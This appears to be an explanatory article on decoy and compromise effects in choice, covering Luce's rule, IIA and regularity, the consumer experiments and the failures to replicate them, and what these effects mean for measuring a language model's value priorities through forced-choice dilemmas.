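# Do decoy and compromise options change which value a language model chooses?

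## What decoys, compromises and value tradeoffs are

A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. A menu effect occurs when the other options on the menu change which of two options someone chooses. Psychologists call this a context effect and have studied it mostly in consumers. For example, a third product that hardly anyone buys can change which of the first two sells better.

Researchers now also test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking them to choose from a list of options. They give a model dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as honesty and kindness or a patient's freedom and the patient's health, and infer from its answers which value it puts first. This inference is safe only if the answers depend on just the two values in conflict. If they also depend on a third option that the model almost never picks, a different list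 of options could have produced a different ranking of values.

### Two care plans and a third

A value tradeoff is a choice in which serving one value more means serving another less. In an invented example, a medical assistant built on a language model has to recommend a care plan for a man with a heart condition. Plan A leaves him at home in charge of his own pills. Under plan B, a nurse visits every day and gives him his doses. The example assumes, unrealistically, that everyone agrees on how many points each plan earns for autonomy and for health. Two more plans will join these options, one at a time.

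| Plan | Autonomy | Health | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | competitor |
| B | 4 | 8 | target |
| D | 3 | 7 | decoy for B |
| E | 1 | 11 | extreme option |

With only A and B on offer, neither plan is better on both values, so the assistant has to put one value above the other. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. When D is added, B dominates it, scoring higher on both autonomy (4 to 3) and health (8 to 7). A does not dominate D, because it scores much higher on autonomy but lower on health (4 to 7). D is therefore asymmetrically dominated, the term that Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) used in the first decoy study, *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They called the added option the decoy, the option it should help the target, and the other original option the competitor. A decoy is meant to shift the choice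 between the original two options, and "decoy" on its own will mean one that is asymmetrically dominated.

Someone who wants more autonomy and more health has no reason to prefer D to B, whatever weight they give to each, so adding D should not affect their choice between A and B. If adding D shifts choices toward B, that is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. Sometimes choices shift toward A instead, which psychologists call a repulsion effect.

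Plan E, a locked hospital ward with excellent doctors, is a different kind of addition because no other plan dominates it. An assistant that cares mainly about health could sensibly choose it. Adding E puts B in the middle on both values, between A's 8 and E's 1 on autonomy and between A's 4 and E's 11 on health. If this shifts choices from A to B, the shift is a compromise effect. But an added option often takes choices mainly from the option it resembles, which is called the similarity effect. E resembles B more than it resembles A, so adding it could instead reduce choices of B. An experiment is needed to find out which effect is stronger.

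"Compromise" can also describe an option that partly serves both values, such as a plan with 6 points for autonomy and 6 for health. An assistant that picks this compromise alternative softens the conflict. A compromise effect concerns only the choice between the original options, where B gains on A because B has become the middle one.

### Luce's rule, IIA and regularity

To decide whether a third option has changed the choice between A and B, one needs to know what the shares would have been if it had not. The usual answer comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that every option i has a fixed positive value v_i, and that the probability of choosing it is this value divided by the sum of the values of everything on the menu:

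P(i) = v_i / Σ v_j

Suppose the assistant is asked many times and recommends A and B equally often, and that D gets 4% of the choices once it is added. Values of 12 for A, 12 for B and 1 for D fit these facts. Without D, A and B each get 12/24, or 50%. With D, A and B each get 12/25, or 48%, and D gets 1/25, or 4%. Adding D reduces the shares of A and B in proportion to their original sizes.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) sets out the axiom behind the rule. The probability of choosing B from the full menu equals the probability of choosing either A or B from that menu, times the probability of choosing B when only those two are on offer. In the example, that is 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. Luce thought of the axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for a consistent chooser whose choices vary from one occasion to the next.

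The axiom is equivalent to a condition on odds, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the notation of Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, it requires for any two menus M and N that both contain options i and j:

P(i | M) / P(j | M) = P(i | N) / P(j | N)

Under the Luce model, if A and B are equally likely to be chosen when they are the only options, they must remain equally likely when other options are added. Regularity is a weaker condition. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one, so P(i | M) ≥ P(i | N) for any option i in M whenever N contains everything in M. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, trace this condition to work by Block and Marschak in 1960.

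Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) note in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that a result that breaks regularity always breaks IIA, but a result can break IIA without breaking regularity. If IIA holds, the odds between the old options stay fixed, so when a new option takes its share, the old options' shares all shrink together and none can grow. Three possible results with D on the menu show the difference.

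| Choices of A / B / D | Share of B | Relative share of B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 48 / 4 | 48% | 50.0% | holds | holds |
| 47 / 49 / 4 | 49% | 51.0% | broken | holds |
| 40 / 56 / 4 | 56% | 58.3% | broken | broken |

In the second row, B's share has risen relative to A's but is still below the 50% it had before D was added. In the third row, the assistant recommends B more often than it did with fewer plans to choose from.

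Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, point out that the decoy, compromise and similarity effects rule out Luce's rule and any other theory that gives each option a single number that stays the same on every menu. The last step of a language model's computation has the same form as Luce's rule. The model assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum. This doesn't guarantee IIA, because the model computes the scores from the whole prompt, which includes the menu. Adding D can therefore change the scores of A and B. Seshadri and colleagues describe the general form of such a chooser, in which an option's utility may differ from menu to menu without restriction, so whether IIA holds has to be tested.

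Breaking these conditions is not always a mistake. Huber and colleagues repeat an example from Corbin and Marley of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If the restaurant adds an even more expensive one, the dish that used to be the most expensive becomes acceptable. The diner is now more likely to choose it, which violates regularity, even though the diner's rule hasn't changed. The options can also provide information. If a locked ward is on the list, the assistant may reasonably conclude that the patient is sicker than it had thought, and move toward B because of that evidence. A decoy such as D makes a cleaner test because it seems to offer little reason of either kind to change the choice.

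### Absolute and relative share

The table has two columns for B because its absolute and relative shares can move in opposite directions. The absolute share is B's share of all choices, and the relative share is B's share of the choices that went to either A or B. In the second row, the absolute share fell from 50% to 49% while the relative share rose by one point, so the decoy slightly hurt B by the first measure and slightly helped it by the second. Regularity constrains absolute shares, while IIA, as it applies to A and B, constrains the relative share.

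Absolute and relative share differ little when the added option is a decoy, because so few people choose it. In the gambling experiment in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, participants chose dominated decoys in 2% of trials but extreme options in 27%. An extreme option can therefore take enough choices from the target to lower its absolute share, even as the target gains on its competitor. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a well-known case with cameras. When buyers were offered a cheap and a mid-range camera, about half chose each. When they could also choose a top-range model, the shares were roughly a quarter, a half and a quarter. The mid-range camera's absolute share stayed the same, but its relative share rose from a half to two thirds.

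Relative shares can also mislead if researchers pool counts across menus. Many experiments use two menus of three options, one with a decoy for B and one with a decoy for A (in the example, a plan with 7 for autonomy and 3 for health). Each plan is the target once, so if the decoys do nothing, the target's relative share averages 50% over the two menus, even when the chooser strongly prefers one plan. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) shows that pooling the counts before computing the share can produce a false effect. Suppose the target beats the competitor 30 to 20 on one menu and loses 10 to 15 on the other. Its relative shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, so there is no effect. Pooling gives the target 40 choices out of 75, or 53%, which looks like an effect. In the paper's simulations,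 the pooled measure could also hide a real effect. Researchers can avoid these errors by computing the share on each menu and then averaging.

Pooling different choosers can also mislead. If half of a set of models choose only on autonomy and half only on health, they split 50/50 between A and B. When E is added, the health half all move from B to E, leaving A with 50% and B with nothing. The pooled data violate IIA, although no model has changed its ranking. Pooling cannot create a violation of regularity in this way, because if adding an option doesn't raise any model's share for A or B, it can't raise the average share either. A regularity violation is therefore stronger evidence of a menu effect than an IIA violation.

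### Reading a value from a model's choices

Experiments on models usually use forced choice, where the model has to answer a question with one of the listed options. *DailyDilemmas* is a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values each action serves. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives the example of Emma, who must decide whether to disclose her health status. A model that chooses disclosure counts as preferring honesty, courage and compassion, among others, to privacy and independence.

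*Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that researchers make models choose between two good things because a model could otherwise endorse both without showing which it prioritizes. It adds that allowing exactly two answers makes the result very sensitive to framing, and cites earlier work in which models moved from "protective" toward "personal" values when they were no longer limited to two answers.

The conditions above concern probabilities, which can't be measured from a single answer. Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or they can read the probability that the model gives to each answer token. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a prompt that suits either method. It shows two situations, asks which is morally worse and tells the model to reply with only a number. Counting requires many answers when effects are small. Distinguishing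 a relative share of 51% from a known baseline of 50%, at two standard errors, takes around nine or ten thousand. And if the software always outputs the likeliest token, a rise in B's probability from 55% to 90% doesn't change any answers, while a rise from 49% to 51% changes all of them.

An option's position in the list also affects the answer. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measured how much weight models give to another party's payoff relative to their own, then reversed the order of the options. After the reversal, GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemma-4-31B were less generous on average, while GPT-5.4 was more generous. This is a particular problem for studying menu effects, because adding an option can change the positions of the others. If D is placed between A and B, for example, B moves from second place to third. An experimenter who uses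 only one order cannot tell whether the decoy or the new position changed the choice.

Researchers therefore show the options in several orders. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten culturally different answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas, and balanced the answers' positions almost perfectly. The models still mildly preferred the first answer. When they chose the Confucian Asian answer, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. Balancing spread the benefit of this preference almost equally across the ten answers.

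### Dominance without agreed numbers

Unlike the care plans, real dilemmas do not come with points. Dominance requires only an agreed order on each attribute, not exact quantities. The order is clear for prices and years of experience, since $1.80 is lower than $2.60 and six years are more than four, but for values it is often open to dispute. In words, plan D might be described as the daily nurse of plan B, except that the clinic fixes the hour of her visit and she brings an older drug. The fixed hour is meant to reduce autonomy and the older drug to worsen health. But a model could take the fixed hour as a sign of reliability, which is good for health, or count the older drug's long safety record in its favour. On either reading, B may no longer dominate D.

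Points would not fully settle whether one option dominates another either. Rath and colleagues distinguish dominance on individual attributes from dominance between whole options, which they define by how people choose between pairs. The target beats the decoy nearly always, while the competitor and the decoy are chosen about equally often. In their example, the task is to pick the largest rectangle. A decoy can be wider than the competitor and still have a smaller area than both other rectangles, so anyone who judges by area will reject it in favour of either one. Similarly, an assistant that adds up the points for the care plans gives A and B 12 each and D 10. It will reject D as readily for A as for B, so for that assistant D is not asymmetrically dominated in the behavioural sense.

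Under this definition, a researcher can check whether D works as a decoy without using points, by offering the model D against B, and D against A, before offering all three together. Without this check, a dilemma in which adding D changes nothing is hard to interpret. The model's preference between the two values may be stable, or the model may never have treated D as clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A.

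## The first consumer experiments and the explanations for them

Huber and colleagues showed that a new brand can win customers for an existing brand that dominates it. Around 1980, a standard assumption in marketing was that a new brand takes customers from existing brands in proportion to their market shares, as Luce's rule implies. Many researchers thought instead that it takes most from the brands it resembles. Neither view allows a new brand to win customers for an existing one.

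### Six products and four kinds of decoy

They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had only two attributes. A beer, for example, had a price per six-pack and a quality rating out of 100 from a blind taste test. They tried decoys in four positions. The table shows these positions for a target beer that is cheaper than its competitor but not as good, and gives the average gain in the target's share across all six products.

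| Option | Price | Quality | Target's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Range decoy | $1.80 | 40 | 13 |
| Extreme range decoy | $1.80 | 30 | 13 |
| Range-frequency decoy | $2.20 | 40 | 8 |
| Frequency decoy | $2.20 | 50 | 4 |

Range decoys are worse than the target on the attribute where the target is already weak (here, quality), and frequency decoys are worse on the attribute where the target is strong (price). Overall, adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average gain was 16 points for television sets but only 2 for lotteries.

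These figures compare different groups of students. To see whether individuals changed their minds, the researchers had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without, a much smaller difference. The researchers suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

The result mattered because it violated regularity. Even the newer theories that had dropped Luce's rule kept this condition, and in 1977 Luce called it the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments missed the effect because people often chose the added options, which hid any boost those options gave to the others. In their own study, people chose the decoys only 2% of the time.

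Dominance is also a problem for any theory that places options on a single scale, where the distance between two options determines how often people prefer one to the other. If everyone prefers B to D, the two must be infinitely far apart. But A must be a finite distance from each, because some people prefer A and others don't, so B and D must also be a finite distance apart.

Dan Ariely popularised the best-known example of a decoy, a subscription offer from *The Economist*. It is weaker evidence because it rests on hypothetical choices by MIT students about one product with one decoy.

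### The middle camera

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect and tested it on 372 marketing students, using choices of televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries and mouthwash. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

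The camera example above comes from *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992). The two original Minolta cameras cost $169.99 and $239.99, and 106 people split evenly between them. When another 115 people could also choose a Minolta at $469.99, the shares were 22%, 57% and 21%, from cheapest to most expensive. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share choosing the $239.99 camera rose from 50% to 72%, a rise of more than three standard errors. Its share of all choices rose by only 7 points, or about one standard error, so this is strong evidence against IIA but not against regularity.

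One test from Simonson's experiment, which Simonson and Tversky reprint, isolates the effect of being in the middle. It adds a third option that nobody can choose, so that option cannot take choices from the other two. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. The 14-hour battery got 43% of the choices. When the list also included a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, marked unavailable, the 14-hour battery's share rose to 60%. When the unavailable battery was instead a 10-hour one with no risk, the 14-hour battery's share fell to 34%.

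### A reason that is easy to defend

Simonson proposed that when people cannot decide which attribute matters more, they choose the option they have the best reason for. In the care-plan example, someone choosing between A and B can defend B only by putting health above autonomy, and others may disagree. Adding D gives them another argument for B, which is that B beats D on both values. This is true whatever anyone's priorities are. It does not show whether B is better than A, but it can break a tie.

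If this is right, the decoy effect should grow when people expect to defend their choices. Simonson promised some students confidentiality and told the others that classmates would see their names and choices and might ask for reasons. Among students promised confidentiality, 67% chose the more expensive of two beers when it dominated the decoy, and 57% chose it when the cheaper beer dominated the decoy. Among those who expected scrutiny, the figures were 87% and 53%. Across four brands of beer and car, the gap between the two figures was on average 17 points wider among students who expected scrutiny.

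Scrutiny did not reliably strengthen the compromise effect in the same experiment, although it had done so in a pilot. The views of another 100 students may explain why. They expected less criticism for choosing a middle option but did not think it easier to justify, and some called people who habitually choose the middle "wishy washy".

Simonson also had students think aloud as they chose. One had rated the importance of a supermarket's distance 10 out of 10 and its variety only 4. The student first picked the nearest store, then noticed that the store with the most variety beat a third store on both attributes, and switched to it. Someone who saw only the final choice would have concluded that variety mattered more to this student than distance. When students chose a dominating option without first saying that one attribute mattered more, only 39% of their choices matched the importance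 ratings they had given beforehand.

Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, also give dominance a central role, but in their theory people look for it to simplify the task. Simonson doubted that people were trying to save effort, because those who expect to explain themselves usually take fewer shortcuts, and his students talked longer before these choices.

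On the reasons account, a decoy should work when the target clearly dominates it and stop working when the dominance is hard to see. The results for the four decoy placements only partly support this. The range-frequency decoy did worse than the range decoys, as expected, since it takes two comparisons to see that the target dominates it. But the frequency decoy did worst, even though the target clearly dominates it by offering the same quality at a lower price.

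### A wider range or an extra step

Huber and colleagues considered another explanation, that people judge a difference against the range of values on the menu. With only two beers, the competitor's 20-point lead in quality covers the whole range. A decoy with a quality of 40 widens the range to 30 points, and one with a quality of 30 widens it to 40, so the same lead looks smaller. A frequency decoy instead adds a price of $2.20 between $1.80 and $2.60, so the target's price advantage spans two steps in the ranking of prices and may look larger.

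This account predicts that the extreme range decoy will work better than the moderate one, but the two worked equally well. It doesn't depend on dominance, so hiding the dominance should make little difference. Huber and colleagues even thought that range effects might be larger on complicated menus, where people can see the range at a glance but miss the dominance. The account also doesn't explain why scrutiny strengthened the effect in Simonson's experiment.

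Simonson and Tversky rejected the range account, citing a 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto in which widening the range had no significant effect. They proposed that people compare the rates at which options trade price for quality. Moving from the target beer to the competitor costs 4 cents per point of quality, which looks expensive because moving from the range decoy costs under 3 cents per point to reach the competitor and nothing to reach the target.

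The comparison can even come from an earlier menu. In one experiment, people chose between gifts that combined cash with book or music coupons, where each extra coupon meant $10 less cash. They had already seen menus that priced a coupon at either $5 or $15, which gave them no information about what a coupon was worth to them. Among those who had seen the $5 price, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 price.

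### Losses that weigh more than gains

Simonson and Tversky explained the compromise effect by extending loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They suggested that people compare each option with the others and give its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. The care plans show how this favours the middle option if, for example, each point of disadvantage counts double.

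- With only A and B on the menu, each gains 4 points on one value and loses 4 on the other, for a score of 4 − 8 = −4. They tie.
- With E added, A has advantages of 4 over B and 7 over E, and equal disadvantages, so it scores 11 − 22 = −11.
- B has advantages of 4 over A and 3 over E, and equal disadvantages, so it scores 7 − 14 = −7. E scores 10 − 20 = −10.

B now leads because it is never far behind another plan on either value.

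Simonson and Tversky used this idea only for the compromise effect, but the same arithmetic yields a decoy effect. When B dominates the added plan, B's lead over A equals the added plan's health score minus A's. For D, that is 7 − 4 = 3. The decoy's autonomy score cancels out, so lowering it further should not strengthen the effect, which fits the equal results for the two range decoys. Lowering the decoy's health score should shrink the effect, which fits the frequency decoy's weak effect. The chooser only has to compare the options value by value and doesn't have to notice dominance. Having to give reasons should change the effect only if disadvantages are harder to defend than to accept privately.

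The extra weight can differ between attributes. When people chose between a cheap cassette player and a top model, 51% took the cheap one. After Simonson and Tversky added a mid-priced player, 9% took the cheap one, 48% the middle one and 43% the top one. Evidently, having the lowest quality put people off far more than having the highest price. If a chooser is similarly more averse to ranking lowest on one value than on another, adding a middle option can push choices toward an extreme.

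Some researchers think these effects may reflect sensible inference instead. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a theory in which buyers are unsure which features they need but know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's. A buyer with average tastes can reasonably pick the middle of the range. People may also infer from a decoy's presence that products like it are popular. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found that the decoy's perceived popularity was one of seven variables that largely explained changes in the size of the effect. Such inferences should matter less to someone who already knows what is on the market. But Simonson and Tversky still found the compromise effect when they showed participants five cameras, including all three from the original test, before they chose.

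### Attention that moves between pairs

The most detailed explanations describe how a decision unfolds. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, by Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, presents a model in which a person compares two options on one attribute at a time. The better option gains evidence equal to the difference, and the other loses the same amount. Attention then moves to another comparison, and the person chooses the first option whose evidence reaches a threshold.

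The key assumption is that people spend longer comparing values that are close together. Plan A beats D by 5 points on autonomy and loses to it by 3 on health, while B beats D by 1 on each. If every comparison took the same time, A and B would both gain 2 points from D's presence. But people spend more time on B's small advantages over D than on A's large one on autonomy, so B tends to reach the threshold first. In the model's account of the compromise effect, no option gains on average, but the middle option's evidence fluctuates more, so it more often reaches the threshold by chance.

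This model predicts that a decoy helps most when it is close to the target and far from the competitor. Huber and colleagues had noticed that their results followed this order, with the frequency decoy closest to the competitor. Hiding the dominance or asking for reasons should matter only if it changes which values people compare and for how long. More unusually, the model predicts that the decoy and compromise effects will reverse if people spend longer comparing dissimilar pairs. To test this, Trueblood and colleagues had participants identify either the most similar or the most dissimilar pair on each attribute before choosing an investment. They report that their experiments, with a total of 317 participants, supported the model.

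Findings on the order of the options give further support. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis of perceptual choices among three options shown side by side. The attraction effect reversed when the competitor was between the target and the decoy, and it was strong in three of the four orders that placed the target next to the decoy. In the report's own experiment, the strength of the effect also depended on the order.

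Theories of this kind and the reasons account make different predictions about longer deliberation. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) proposes a model in which menu effects arise because people stop deliberating as soon as only one option remains. If the process continued until it settled, choices would satisfy IIA. More thought should therefore weaken a decoy's effect, whereas on Simonson's account it may only give the chooser time to find the argument for the target.

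### What a language model could share

A language model could produce the same shift in shares through any of these mechanisms, or through none of them. A model that writes out its reasoning can use B's superiority to D as an argument for B, as the supermarket shopper did. If that argument drives the shift, the shift should grow when the model is asked for a justification and shrink when the dominance is harder to see. A model that must answer with a single token can't write out the argument first, so a shift there would need another explanation.

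Language models also have a component called attention, but the shared name is misleading. This component gives different weights to many parts of the prompt at once and does not require the model to compare options one pair at a time. If the decoy's effect on a model's choice depended on whether it was listed next to the target, the result would resemble the human pattern, but it would not show that the process is the same.

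A model may also have learned about the decoy effect from its training text, which probably includes many descriptions of it. It could then favour the target on a familiar menu of beers or subscriptions by imitation. Moving the decoy is a harder test, because learning only that decoys help the target would not lead a model to respond more to a range decoy than to a frequency decoy.

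## How well the consumer findings have replicated

By 2014, dozens of decoy experiments had been published, and most reported an effect. A 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee had found the effect in products ranging from restaurants to light bulbs. But that year, two papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research* reported long series of attempts to produce the effect, most of which failed.

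### Numbers against pictures and tastes

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) observed that nearly all the successful experiments described each product by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Shoppers rarely encounter quality as a number, so in 19 studies the researchers let people see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. For example, people chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange also on offer, or between photographed hotel rooms at different prices.

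None of the 19 studies showed a significant decoy effect. The target's share rose in three, stayed the same in two and fell in 14. Among people who had tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39% when they could also choose a half-strength grape. The share choosing Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52% when the menu included a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water, and this was the only clearly significant fall.

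These are absolute shares. In the hotel study, the target's share fell from 70% to 67%, but 13% of people chose the decoy, so the target's share relative to the competitor rose from 70% to 77%. The target's relative share rose in six or seven of the 19 studies. Frederick and colleagues used absolute share, the stricter measure, because they were testing for violations of regularity. The 19 studies are strong evidence against such violations and weaker evidence against a shift in relative share, although relative share also fell more often than it rose.

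Three further experiments are more informative because they changed only how the options were displayed. In two, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and saw the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In the third, people chose between televisions and saw picture quality either as a rating or as a sample photograph.

| Choice | Display | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
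|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles (507 people) | numbers | 14% | 28% |
| | wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles (791 people) | numbers | 21% | 37% |
| | wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | numbers | 33% | 57% |
| | photographs | 53% | 35% |

The decoy raised the target's share in every test that used numbers, but in none that used pictures. The fall in the target's share for televisions shown with photographs was just short of statistical significance, and it did not recur when 4,033 people answered a similar question online. That larger test again found a decoy effect with numbers, but only after the researchers subtracted an allowance for people who had clicked at random. In the raw data, the target's share barely changed, from 29% without the decoy to 28% with it.

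The table also shows that when the decoy was offered, people chose the risky gamble about equally often in both displays. The displays differed mainly when there was no decoy, because the wheel had already made the risky gamble more popular. In 2018, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson reported that decoys help the target more often when it starts out as the less popular option. In all three experiments, the target started lower with numbers than with pictures, so part of the difference in the decoy's effect may come from the starting point rather than the display.

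Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five comparisons that used only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description. They found it in none of the 27 comparisons in which people could perceive at least one attribute directly. They also failed to replicate several well-known results, including the subscription offer from *The Economist*. Their replication closest to a written dilemma was of a 1987 study by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart, which described quality with both a rating and words. The effect replicated with both, but disappeared when Frederick and colleagues kept only the words.

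Yang and Lynn (2014) reached a similar result with different products in the second paper, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 classes of product, and obtained 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Chance alone would produce only four or five at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect was probably real on some menus. It was much smaller when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options. Hasan and colleagues describe one of the scenarios, in which people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a drink called "Cola" as the decoy for Coca-Cola.

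### Conditions for a fair test

Huber, Payne and Puto, who discovered the effect, replied the same year that a decoy should work only under certain conditions. Rath and colleagues list four obstacles from that reply. People may already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, may fail to notice that the target dominates the decoy, or may differ widely in how they weight each attribute. They may also find the decoy repellent or attractive in its own right.

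Many of the failed studies look vulnerable to these objections. Adding a weaker grape drink will not make someone who dislikes grape flavour choose grape Kool-Aid. If half the tasters love cherry and half love grape, the two flavours get equal shares even though nobody is undecided, so a decoy would not change anyone's choice. A mouldy orange used as a decoy could put people off oranges altogether.

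The gamble results are harder to dismiss, because people evidently saw that the decoy was worse. When Frederick and colleagues asked people to estimate the chances from the wheels, the average answers were 71% and 28%, against true values of 73% and 28%. Almost nobody in the first two gambling experiments chose the decoy, with either display. Yet when the chances were shown on a wheel, adding the decoy did not make people more likely to choose the target.

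The reply also narrows the original claim. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that decoy experiments have studied only people who are close to indifferent between the target and the competitor. A gain of 10 or 15 points among these people is therefore little evidence of how a decoy affects people with a settled preference.

In a later study, *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) tried to satisfy both the critics and the defenders. They had people choose between films based on their titles. According to Rath and colleagues, the study met all four conditions and found an effect of precisely zero. Trendl and colleagues concluded that the decoy effect may be limited to the artificial options used in laboratories.

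### Amounts and kinds

Besides realism, films differ from gambles in that two films differ mostly in kind, while a probability is an amount, whether it appears as a percentage or as part of a wheel. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but not that green is twice red. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed that this distinction between amount and kind matters more than the one between numbers and pictures. They also noted that animals show the decoy effect, which suggests that it doesn't depend on numerals.

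In the first experiment, about 1,500 people chose which olive oil to buy from photographs of the bottles. Bigger bottles cost more, and the decoy was the same size and price as its target but only partly full. Other experiments used pictures that differed in kind, such as logos in two typefaces. The decoy logo used the target's typeface with badly spaced letters.

| Choice | What the pictures varied | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
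|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, big bottle as target | size and amount of oil | 43% | 70% |
| Oil, small bottle as target | size and amount of oil | 58% | 80% |
| Scarves | pattern and colour | 65% | 55% |
| Logos | typeface and letter spacing | 55% | 46% |
| Arrow signs | colours and shape | 40% | 32% |

These shares leave out the people who chose the decoy, but in the olive oil experiment there were only 24 of them, far too few to account for the gains. The result clearly violates regularity, even though participants saw no numbers. It also held when the researchers put price tags on the bottles. Decoys also worked for seats at different distances from two speakers, game tables with different winning areas, and photographic prints of different size and sharpness.

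For scarves, logos and signs, Brendl and colleagues found the opposite, a repulsion effect. The scarf result is the least secure, because the researchers had to exclude nearly half the participants for preferring the decoy to the target or being unable to decide. The other two results don't have this problem, since only 1.5% of participants who saw the decoy logo chose it, and only 0.2% of those who saw the decoy sign chose the sign, which had a distorted arrow. The sign experiment was also a demanding test because its target began as the less popular option, which a decoy should have the best chance of helping.

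Brendl and colleagues tentatively suggest that people group a target with a decoy of the same colour or style, so the bad option makes the good one seem worse. The Kool-Aid and bottled-water results would fit this account. On the care-plan menu, an assistant would show the same effect if it treated plan D as a poor version of nursing at home and rated plan B lower as a result.

This distinction does not fully settle the dispute. Frederick and colleagues found no effect when they showed the chance of winning on a wheel, even though a wheel makes the amount visible. Brendl and colleagues' account allows for this result, because they hold that visible amounts make the effect more likely but do not guarantee it.

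### Triangles, stars and rectangles

Repulsion effects can also occur when every attribute is an amount. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) showed participants three options at the corners of a triangle, each drawn as a pair of partly filled bars. In one session, the bars stood for the two equally likely prizes of a lottery, and participants chose the lottery they wanted. In another, the same participants looked for the option with the largest filled area. The researchers expected a decoy effect for the lotteries, but they found a small repulsion effect in both tasks, with the target's relative share at 48.7% for the lotteries and 48.1% for the visual judgments.

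The study had only 55 participants, but each made 1,400 choices, so it could detect such small departures from 50%. Eye tracking showed that participants looked back and forth more often between the two bars of one option than between the same bar of different options. The more they compared the same bar across options, the more often they chose the target. This fits the idea that a decoy helps the target through comparisons of one attribute at a time, although the link between eye movements and choices is only a correlation.

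Rath and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on their behavioural definition of dominance. They argued that a decoy should not help the target if people reject it as readily for the competitor as for the target, which can happen with rectangles. To test this, they designed star-like shapes and asked participants which one would need the least sand to fill it out into a square. When participants compared two shapes at a time, they were 18 percentage points more accurate at rejecting the decoy for the target than for the competitor, compared with 8.5 points for rectangles.

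They then put three stars in a triangle, the layout that had produced reversals. The target's relative share among 42 students was 53.7%, a small but clear decoy effect, so a triangular layout does not prevent one. Rectangles in the same layout produced no effect in either direction, and a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with bars also pointed to no effect rather than a reversal. The comparison between stars and rectangles does not completely isolate dominance, because the stars were also stranger and harder to judge. Rath and colleagues suggest that unclear dominance might also explain the zero effect for films. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking people to choose between the decoy film and each of the others in turn.

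### A large test of presentation

Hasan and colleagues tested several of the proposed conditions together in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data. They recruited 2,293 people online, most of whom chose among three versions of each of six products, including paper towels, laptops and apartments. The options appeared as numbers or bar graphs, in two layouts and all six orders, for a total of 24 forms of presentation.

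The target gained in all 24 conditions, and the gain was significant in 23. On average, people chose the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor, a relative share of about 60%. The effect was somewhat stronger with numbers than with bar graphs (62% against 58%). It was strongest, at 66%, when people saw the decoy first, then the target, then the competitor, and weakest, at 56% and 57%, when the competitor was between the other two. Showing the options in rows or columns made no difference on average, although earlier experiments by Cataldo and Cohen had found no effect in one of these arrangements.

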